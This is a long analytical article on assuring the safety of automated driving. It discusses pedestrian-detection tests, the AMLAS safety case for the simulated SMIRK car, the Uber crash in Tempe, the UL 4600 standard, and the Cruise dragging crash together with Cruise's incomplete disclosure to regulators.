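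Suppose that 5% of the pedestrians a car meets at night wear reflective strips, and the car fails to brake for any of these pedestrians. Its real miss rate at night is then at least 5%, even if it has never hit a mannequin in a black shirt in tests. Another thousand runs with the same mannequin would make the test score more precise but no closer to the real miss rate.

Burton and colleagues break the argument for that step into four claims: the sample can expose the faults that matter, it represents the conditions of use, the score correlates with real performance, and the result extends to the whole range of inputs, including those that trigger failures nobody has identified. The federal mannequin does reasonably well on the third claim, since a car that hits it would probably hit a person in similar clothes. It does badly on the other three as soon as clothing varies.

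Large collections of photographs have similar weaknesses. Burton and colleagues note that a test set tends to share the biases of the training set, and that even a representative one may contain too few of the rare, critical cases. A good overall score can also hide a systematic fault, such as relying too much on legs to recognize pedestrians.

To look for that fault, they trained a small network on street photographs and picked out ten of its feature maps, the intermediate patterns it computes, that responded mainly to the lower body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. The maps were active for 80% to 85% of the pedestrians before they were covered, and for only 5% to 25% afterward. This is limited evidence of a fault, because the researchers had chosen maps that responded to legs and should have expected the drop. In their sample photograph,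 the network still detected a woman whose lower half was covered. The experiment is more useful as a demonstration that developers can find out what a detector relies on before it misses someone on the road because of their clothing.

### A safety case for a simulated car

York also produced a method for building such arguments, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages and calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence. Each later stage ends in its own argument, and together these arguments make up the safety case for the learned component. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists applications of AMLAS to small research vehicles and to a part of Baidu's open-source driving software that predicts how other road users will move. The fullest public example for pedestrians is *Ergo,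 SMIRK is Safe*.

SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever put it in a real car. Even so, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project had to obscure who had contributed what. Its operational design domain covers only very easy driving conditions, on a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian.

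When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the object behaves plausibly (for instance, that it is not flying). The car brakes only if the detection passes all of these checks, and then it brakes as hard as it can.

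The first AMLAS stage defines what the learned component must achieve. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking unnecessarily, which the researchers call ghost braking. They rated a miss as more severe than ghost braking but easier to control, because the driver can still brake after a miss but can do nothing if the car suddenly stops by itself.

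The second stage turns these hazards into numerical limits on misses and false detections. The detector must also locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm and process at least ten images a second. It must find pedestrians in any upright pose and of any size or appearance. The researchers added size and appearance after a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the draft separately and then met to compare findings. A car that misses pedestrians wearing reflective strips would breach the appearance requirement.

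The third part of the safety case, on data, is weaker. The researchers decided whom the car might meet by going through the simulator's catalogue of human figures rather than by studying traffic or accident records. The catalogue had six adults in casual or office clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Each figure walked or ran through 616 scenarios, which varied in speed, angle and distance. In another 100 scenarios, spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossed the road as objects the car should not brake for.

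The researchers then used different figures in each dataset. Two men and a woman in ordinary clothes went into the development data, and another man and woman into the developers' own tests. A businesswoman, the child and the construction worker appeared only in the verification data. This was a good decision because the final check used people the network had never seen. In the fourth stage, the developers trained the network and set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian high enough to limit false detections.

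In the fifth stage, engineers from a partner company that had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. The filter in the last column is the second network, which checks for unfamiliar images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
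| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, SMIRK fails the third requirement, partly because the detector mistakes pyramids for people. With the filter, it passes the third but fails the fourth as the researchers first wrote it. That version allowed the detector to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences. In their results, the researchers apply a 3% limit instead, and on that basis *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the system meets every requirement.

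The last stage tests the detector in the complete system. From 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, angle and speed, the researchers picked 25 that together covered every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but it still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost full speed, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. Both runs count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, but they would fail the American no-contact criterion. SMIRK did not brake for any of the cubes, cones or other shapes.

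### The construction worker

The filter compresses the part of the image around the detected object and then rebuilds it. Because it was trained only on the development data, it rebuilds similar images well and strange ones badly, so a large error suggests that the object is unfamiliar. SMIRK then does not brake, which is correct if the object is a traffic cone but wrong if it is a pedestrian who looks unusual.

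The verification results count misses by type of pedestrian, and the construction worker is the only adult man in that data. Turning on the filter raised the number of missed images of him from 54 to 2,600. The number rose from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child, who was mostly too far away to matter.

All of the filter's extra misses occurred within 50 metres of the car. Since every figure went through the same scenarios, about 30,600 of the images should show the construction worker at that range, which puts his miss rate at a little over 8%, above the 7% limit. The system as a whole passes, with 3.2%, because the filter hardly ever rejected the other two figures. The researchers calculated separate rates for children, whom they regarded as the most troublesome group, but not for the construction worker. He is also missing from their log of erroneous behaviour,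 which lists children, partly hidden pedestrians and objects very close to the car.

This result should not be overstated, because the detector itself recognised the construction worker almost perfectly, and the complete system braked for him in all four scenarios in which he appeared. Something other than his clothes may have affected the filter. But once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly whatever later images show, so one bad image could prevent the car from braking. The result is uncomfortable because the researchers describe this safety mechanism as the main contribution of their project.

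### Finding the clothing failure beforehand

FMVSS 127 would not have exposed the failure IIHS found, because its test mannequins always wear the same clothes. Once the problem is known, though, a test is an excellent way to stop it recurring. NHTSA could specify the width and position of reflective strips as precisely as it specifies a black shirt, which would meet the requirement that standards be stated in "objective terms". The standard's history suggests that the amendment would take years.

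A track test also revealed the failure in the first place. Kidd and Spivey changed the mannequin's clothes in a familiar test procedure, and needed neither access to the software nor a theory of how it worked. A regulator could similarly draw the outfit at random from a published list, which would make it harder for manufacturers to design for one mannequin. The test could still miss this failure if nobody thought to include reflective strips on the list.

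With a safety case built using AMLAS, someone would have been more likely to raise the question before any car was on sale. The developer has to state which pedestrians the car will meet and why the data covers them, and a reviewer who has seen road workers at night might well ask about reflective clothing. But the SMIRK researchers could have replied, correctly, that their system works only by day. A developer of a night-time system who also relied on a simulator's catalogue would need the catalogue to include a figure with reflective strips and the simulator to reproduce how the strips look in headlights. Without both, the safety case could contain a long argument that the system meets the requirement on appearance but no evidence about reflective clothing.

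SMIRK's results are a reason to be cautious about reviewers too. Independent engineers produced the figures on the construction worker, and the paper then concluded that every requirement was met. Anyone can redo the arithmetic only because the researchers published the whole case, including the data, which carmakers do not normally do.

A simple remedy would be to apply each numerical limit separately to every type of pedestrian, as the researchers did for children. This would turn part of the safety case into a set of small performance standards. It would have caught the problem with the construction worker, who was in the data, but it would not catch problems with types of pedestrian that nobody had thought to include.

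## The Tempe crash and UL 4600, a standard for safety arguments

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test car. Nobody had required Uber to pass a test or submit a safety case before using public roads, so the crash was not a failure of either approach. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published enough of the car's data for others to work out what each approach might have caught. In 2020, an American standards body issued UL 4600, which specifies what a safety case for a driverless vehicle must contain.

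### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane when Herzberg started crossing from the median on its left. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or action |
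|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer around it |
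| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. A one-second block on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The block ends. The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |

The human operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each new label the software had no record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary. It also didn't include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never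 labelled Herzberg as one.

Uber had added the block on braking because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. For one second, the software checked the hazard while the operator was supposed to take over, although no alert told her to. After that, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe.

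The limits on braking probably mattered more than the one-second block. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the block began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Under Uber's limits, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If the car had started braking at once but kept to those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 55 km/h.

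### Learned and designed failures

Of the failures, the unstable label most plausibly came from a learned component. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and any classifier can be expected to make some mistakes of this kind. But engineers had written the rules that made these mistakes so dangerous. If the software had kept Herzberg's earlier positions when the label changed, it would have had a record of something moving sideways towards the car's lane.

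This division isn't exact. In one passage the NTSB says the system didn't label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk, but elsewhere it treats the missing label and the missing crossing goal as separate limitations. Uber later ran its own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, and reported that the new version recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The new version had both a better classifier and better rules, so we can't tell from this result which improvement would have saved her.

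Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no mechanism for choosing between conflicting brake commands. Volvo, which made the SUV, simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later re-created the crash on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had changed the radar frequency and both systems could run together.

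The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from each car to run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched recordings from the operator-facing cameras, though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

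A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators met such pedestrians "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber also trained operators on a closed course with dummies that stepped into the road. Operator training therefore covered this hazard, but the developers had not given the prediction software a corresponding goal. In the terms of ISO 21448, the situation was known and hazardous, although the particular sequence of labels may well have been new.

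A track test like Thatcham's would very likely have exposed the problem. A test with an ordinary mannequin might not have, because without the bicycle the software could have consistently classified the mannequin as a pedestrian and predicted the crossing from its movement. Arizona required neither a test nor a plan from companies that kept an operator in the car. The federal government invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one by late 2019, when 62 held testing permits in California. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments mandatory and having NHTSA evaluate them, which would be a step towards requiring safety cases.

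### What UL 4600 requires

Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards organisation, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. Philip Koopman, the engineer who said that machine learning breaks the V, led the drafting with his company, Edge Case Research. The current edition is the third, from March 2023. It added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance and no acceptable level of risk. A developer conforms by producing a safety case that covers the required topics, including risk analysis, the design process, testing, data and interaction with people outside the vehicle.

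UL 4600 would not have covered Uber's tests in Tempe. The first edition did not cover road testing, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) excludes a human driver's vigilance because the standard assumes that nobody is supervising. UL 4600 therefore does not address what the NTSB considered the probable cause of the crash. It is more relevant to the software, which in a finished product would have had no human operator as a backup.

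Under each numbered clause, the standard lists "prompt elements", points that the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) gives their five classes: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. A pitfall describes a known way for an argument to go wrong. Developers may leave out topics that do not apply to their vehicle. Koopman told Mobility Engineering, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, that the list is long so that developers do not miss something that matters. The lists are not exhaustive, so UL also expects developers to add their own items.

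An independent assessor must then review the safety case. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide, this assessor can still be an employee of the developer, and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts from the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The developer need not show the safety case to the public or to any outside body. The assessor's report covers how far the developer has conformed to the standard, but not the contents of the safety case.

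### Indicators that a claim is false

UL 4600's most distinctive requirement is the use of safety performance indicators to check the safety case after the evidence is in. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, contrast these indicators with ordinary metrics. How smoothly a car corners is useful to know, but it isn't a safety performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it. A 1% miss rate on one camera isn't one either, until somebody has worked out what miss rate the whole vehicle can tolerate.

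For pedestrians like Herzberg, one branch of a safety case might look like this. The numbers are invented.

- Claim: on its mapped city roads, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, the vehicle does not hit pedestrians who cross away from marked crossings.
  - Argument: it is enough that the vehicle tracks them continuously, expects them to cross anywhere, and brakes as hard as necessary.
    - Sub-claim: the vehicle keeps track of everyone crossing the road, whatever they are carrying or pushing.
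      - Evidence: night tests with mannequins pushing bicycles, prams and shopping trolleys.
      - Indicator: of the objects that cross the road within 100 metres ahead, at most 1 in 1,000 loses its recorded path on the way.
    - Sub-claim: the vehicle can predict a crossing at any point on the road.
      - Evidence: a review of the prediction rules, and simulated crossings at random points on the map.
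    - Sub-claim: the vehicle uses its full braking power when a collision is imminent.
      - Evidence: braking tests, and records of how often false alarms cause hard braking.

AMLAS could supply much of the detail under the first sub-claim. The other two concern rules that programmers wrote, and a reviewer at Uber who asked for evidence on them would have found none. The branch also ends at the collision, so it would not cover what a car does afterwards, which became the central issue in the Cruise crash.

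Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 crossing objects in its first month, and two of them lose their recorded path. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, two or more losses will occur in about a quarter of such months, so engineers should look at the recordings but can't yet conclude that the claim is false. Five or more would occur in fewer than one such month in 200. Koopman and Kane make the same point about rarer events. If a safety case allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident might be the one it allows for, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether there are too many.

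A violation makes the sub-claim false and removes part of the support for the claim above it. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says that a violation should trigger a repair process, which may include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause and correct the vehicle or the argument. In this example, the company might keep the cars off the road at night, change the software so that a new label no longer erases the path, and repeat the mannequin tests. It would then have to revise the safety case, because the old evidence supported a claim that proved false.

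Wagner and Carlan distinguish leading indicators, such as perception failures, from lagging ones, such as crashes. Uber's records show why the difference matters. Before Herzberg's death, its cars had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and none of the others injured a pedestrian. A lagging indicator based on collisions with pedestrians would therefore have stayed at zero until she died. But the cars had made 50,000 trips round an 18-kilometre loop. If they met someone crossing away from a crosswalk on only one trip in 100, the logs would have contained about 500 chances to notice that the software was failing to keep track of people's paths.

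Somebody has to anticipate lost paths before they can be counted. An indicator attached to a broader claim is more useful for open-world failures, because it can reveal a problem even if nobody has listed the cause. For example, a count of near misses with pedestrians would rise whether the cause was a lost path, an unusual coat or something nobody had thought of. However, this indicator reveals the problem only after some pedestrians have nearly been hit.

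### The ISO documents

Two newer international documents partly overlap with UL 4600. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, calls for an assurance argument about a vehicle's AI components. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system. In the Tempe crash, the unstable label would fall mainly under ISO/PAS 8800, and the lost path and the limits on braking mainly under ISO/TS 5083.

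Neither is a full international standard yet. ISO uses a publicly available specification (PAS) for urgent needs and must convert or withdraw it after at most six years. It uses a technical specification (TS) for subjects where work is still developing. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complementary and the older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as insufficient by themselves for automated driving. This seems right. A developer could use the ISO documents to decide what work to do and UL 4600 to check that the resulting argument has no obvious gaps, but none of these documents sets a threshold that a regulator could use to pass or fail a system.

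### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, which was supposed to identify this kind of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work would have found this one. Almost everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer.

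Two provisions of UL 4600 might address this problem. The first, independent assessment, is weak. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which supported the safety case without having properly read BAE's reports. UL 4600 permits an assessor who is less independent than QinetiQ was. The assessor may work for the developer, and mainly checks that the documents are complete and traceable. Such an assessor would notice a hazard that was still open, but might well miss one that somebody had closed with a bad argument.

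Safety performance indicators are a better answer. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. If the safety case had claimed that these ducts do not leak, with an indicator attached, the burst would have shown that the claim was false nearly two years before the fire. But people knew about the burst at the time, and it did not lead anyone to correct the safety case. An indicator helps only if somebody has to act on it and has the power to ground the fleet, and a voluntary standard that keeps the safety case inside the company can't ensure that. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for risks.

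### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has studied software accidents for decades, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret ambiguous evidence as support. Engineers already believe in what they have built, so a safety specialist contributes most by trying to show that the system is unsafe. A more detailed safety case would not remove this bias, because a biased author can fill in the extra detail.

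UL 4600 does offer some protection against authors overlooking flaws in their own safety arguments. Wagner and Carlan describe its prompts as questions of the form "Have you considered this?", and its pitfalls direct authors to mistakes they would rather not look for. Koopman and Kane start from the possibility that the developer has forgotten a reason why a claim might be false, and an indicator can provide evidence against the claim whatever its author believes.

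This answers perhaps half of the objection. The prompts come from people with no stake in the vehicle, and a good reviewer can hold the developer to them. But the developer still chooses the claims, measurements and thresholds, and a developer who is sure the car is safe can easily choose thresholds it will meet. Koopman and Kane also write that anything missing from the safety case is by definition unrelated to safety. They mean this to stop people from keeping safety-related matters elsewhere, but under schedule pressure it could just as easily become an excuse for omissions. A more complete answer would be to pay a separate team to attack the safety case and publish the defeaters it finds. The requirement for independent assessment does not go that far.

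On the other hand, Uber had not written a safety case before the crash. Its engineers overlooked jaywalking pedestrians without a biased argument to mislead them, and outsiders had no written claim to challenge. Leveson's alternative, a hazard analysis to find ways the system could cause harm, would probably have helped Uber more than a safety case written to reassure. But UL 4600 also requires risk analysis, so developers don't have to choose between them.

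### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Leveson also complained that most writing on safety cases is opinion or advice on how to prepare one, with little data on whether they work. Habli and colleagues still found little such data in 2020. There appear to be no crash statistics for UL 4600 itself, and any would be hard to interpret, because a company that volunteers to follow a demanding standard is probably more careful than one that doesn't.

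UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Wagner and Carlan, who defend the standard, work for a company that helped write it and advises other companies on safety cases. They accept that a developer can't prove before release that its vehicles are safer than human drivers, because serious crashes are too rare. They propose to justify a release by combining testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from the road, and then to check whether the leading indicators predicted the crashes that followed.

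This is a sensible way to find out whether one company's safety case was right, but it doesn't show whether writing safety cases prevents more deaths than spending the same money on track tests or better sensors. The lack of evidence is a reason not to accept a safety case as a substitute for testing, but it is a poor reason to prefer tests alone, since the evidence for performance standards is also thin. For Uber, either approach might have been enough, whether an afternoon of testing with a mannequin and a bicycle or a question about where the software expected people to cross.

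## Cruise in San Francisco: a hazard after the collision

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, had much of what Uber lacked in Tempe, including permits from two California agencies and a published safety report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Most human drivers in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit her too, but few would have driven on.

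Most of the evidence comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote its technical annex. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two documents into one timeline. He recommends assuming that both show Cruise in the best possible light, since the company commissioned them to regain public trust.

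### The crash

At 9:29 pm the robotaxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left set off from a traffic light. The woman then started crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 9 km/h | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 22 km/h | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 24 km/h | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan |
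| −2.9 | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | 30 km/h | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 31 km/h | The software orders the car to brake and steer away |
| 0 | 30 km/h | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 12 km/h | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

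Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had commanded braking the moment she landed, yet concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable". These findings can both be true because the calculation allows no time for the software to recognise her. A human driver needs at least 1.1 seconds to react. The careful driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, so a regulator using that standard would have excused the first collision.

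Koopman is more critical of the robotaxi's driving. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. California law tells drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route. A cautious driver who saw a pedestrian stranded in the next lane would have slowed down.

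### How the software misread the collision

Exponent found no broken sensors and no software faults, so the failure was a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the robotaxi was tracking her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was in the road ahead, not because it had recognised a person.

The software chose its response to a collision based on which side of the car was hit, and it inferred that side from the object's last tracked position. By then the woman was so low and close that the lidars (laser sensors that measure distance) could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

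A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body was holding the car back, which made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. The car stopped only because the software treated this mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

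As in Tempe, learned components probably made some of the early mistakes, and rules that engineers had chosen made those mistakes dangerous. Cruise used deep learning to predict how people and vehicles would move. But better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging, because the collision rules already treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The robotaxi drove off even though those rules had classed the collision as one with a person.

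### When pulling over is dangerous

California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state for when something goes wrong. Pulling over is the obvious way to do this, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block a fire engine. Cruise had also been criticized because its stranded cars clogged San Francisco streets that August, and Koopman suspects that such criticism influenced the design.

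Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but if somebody is under the car, it is about the worst thing the car can do, and the harm far outweighs the inconvenience of a blocked lane. The car would not have had to wait long for help. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. One of them later described seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, although Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation never established exactly what the team saw. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving could have avoided the dragging entirely.

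### What California had approved

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and it approved Cruise's in September 2021. According to the DMV, a manufacturer must certify that it has tested its vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. It also needs insurance or a bond worth $5 million, and a plan for dealing with police and other first responders. The state set no driving test with a pass mark.

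The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, allowed Cruise in June 2022 to charge for driverless rides at night with up to 30 cars. Its decision, *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), rests largely on Cruise's Passenger Safety Plan, which covered matters such as helping riders find the right car and dealing with hostile people. When San Francisco's transport agencies raised concerns about how the cars behaved in traffic, Cruise replied that the cars' technical ability to recognise legal parking spaces and respond to emergency vehicles was a matter for the DMV. The CPUC acknowledged that it had too little data to weigh the risks against the benefits. Its public review of Cruise's plans therefore dealt mainly with passengers, and the DMV, which was responsible for the driving, relied heavily on the manufacturer's word.

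Six months later, Cruise (2022) applied to run 100 cars across the whole city at all hours, citing nearly five million miles of driving, just over 600,000 of them driverless. The CPUC approved the application in August 2023. The application mentions a "process in the event of a collision", which both agencies received. Cruise's public safety report also explained when a malfunctioning car would pull over, which is a different situation from a collision.

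Cruise never published a full safety case. Exponent saw internal documents justifying where a car might pull over, but Cruise blacked out the rules that matched each kind of collision to a response. So outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Cruise had argued that moving after a side impact was safe, or what evidence they used.

### Could a test or a hazard analysis have caught it?

No plausible list of track tests would have included a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another. Tests like those in FMVSS 127 also don't measure what a car does after it hits the mannequin, because any contact is already a failure.

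A test of the car's behavior after a collision would be inexpensive, but it could miss this failure. If testers had let the car hit a standing mannequin squarely and watched it for another ten seconds, it might well have correctly identified a frontal impact, made an emergency stop and passed. To expose the failure, they would have needed a figure lying low near the front left corner, and possibly a map with the same error. A more robust rule would cover the outcome, and could require a car that has hit something that might be a person to stay where it is until a human confirms that it can move. Testers could check this with mannequins in many positions.

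Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the woman through the impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly described the crash as an "edge case". These descriptions may be fair for how she came to be in front of the robotaxi. But analysts can take each action that the car performs by itself and work out when it would hurt someone, without predicting how a person gets under the car. Moving off after a collision would obviously hurt someone who was under it. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened.

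Cruise's engineers had probably identified this hazard, since they had programmed an emergency stop for frontal impacts, but relied on a weak safeguard against it. To choose between stopping and pulling over, the software had to locate a person when the sensors could detect least of her. A reviewer would have found this weakness by asking for evidence that the software could identify the side of impact when someone had fallen. A safety case would have given an outside reviewer a reason to ask, but California did not require one.

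### What Cruise told the regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise briefed several government bodies that day, and Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed what the company told each one.

| Audience | 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| News media | A video without the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |
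| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, and no mention of the dragging. Cruise sent the full video that afternoon | Two written reports omitted the dragging. A third included it in November |
| DMV | No mention of the dragging. Most Cruise staff recalled showing the full video, but the DMV recalled footage that ended at the first stop | Cruise supplied the full video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without interruptions. Officials asked about the second movement and Cruise confirmed it | |
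| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, with a written account that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. While preparing to meet NHTSA, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it at the meeting. Some attendees recalled Cruise's presenter saying that the last thing anyone would want is to move the car with a pedestrian underneath, but he did not mention that the car had done so.

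Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish an intent to mislead them. It also recorded a second-hand account that a Cruise employee had said something like "we dodged a bullet" after attending the DMV meeting. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

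The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the defect might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said its update would have kept the car still on 2 October.

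The fines were small. In January, Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered the CPUC $75,000 when the penalty could have reached $1.5 million. The commission settled for $112,500 that June. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 under the agreement with prosecutors. The commercial damage was far greater. Vogt resigned, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

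### Relying on the developer's candour

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. The cars kept driving in San Francisco for three more weeks with software that could have done the same thing again. For part of that time, the DMV did not know enough about the crash to object.

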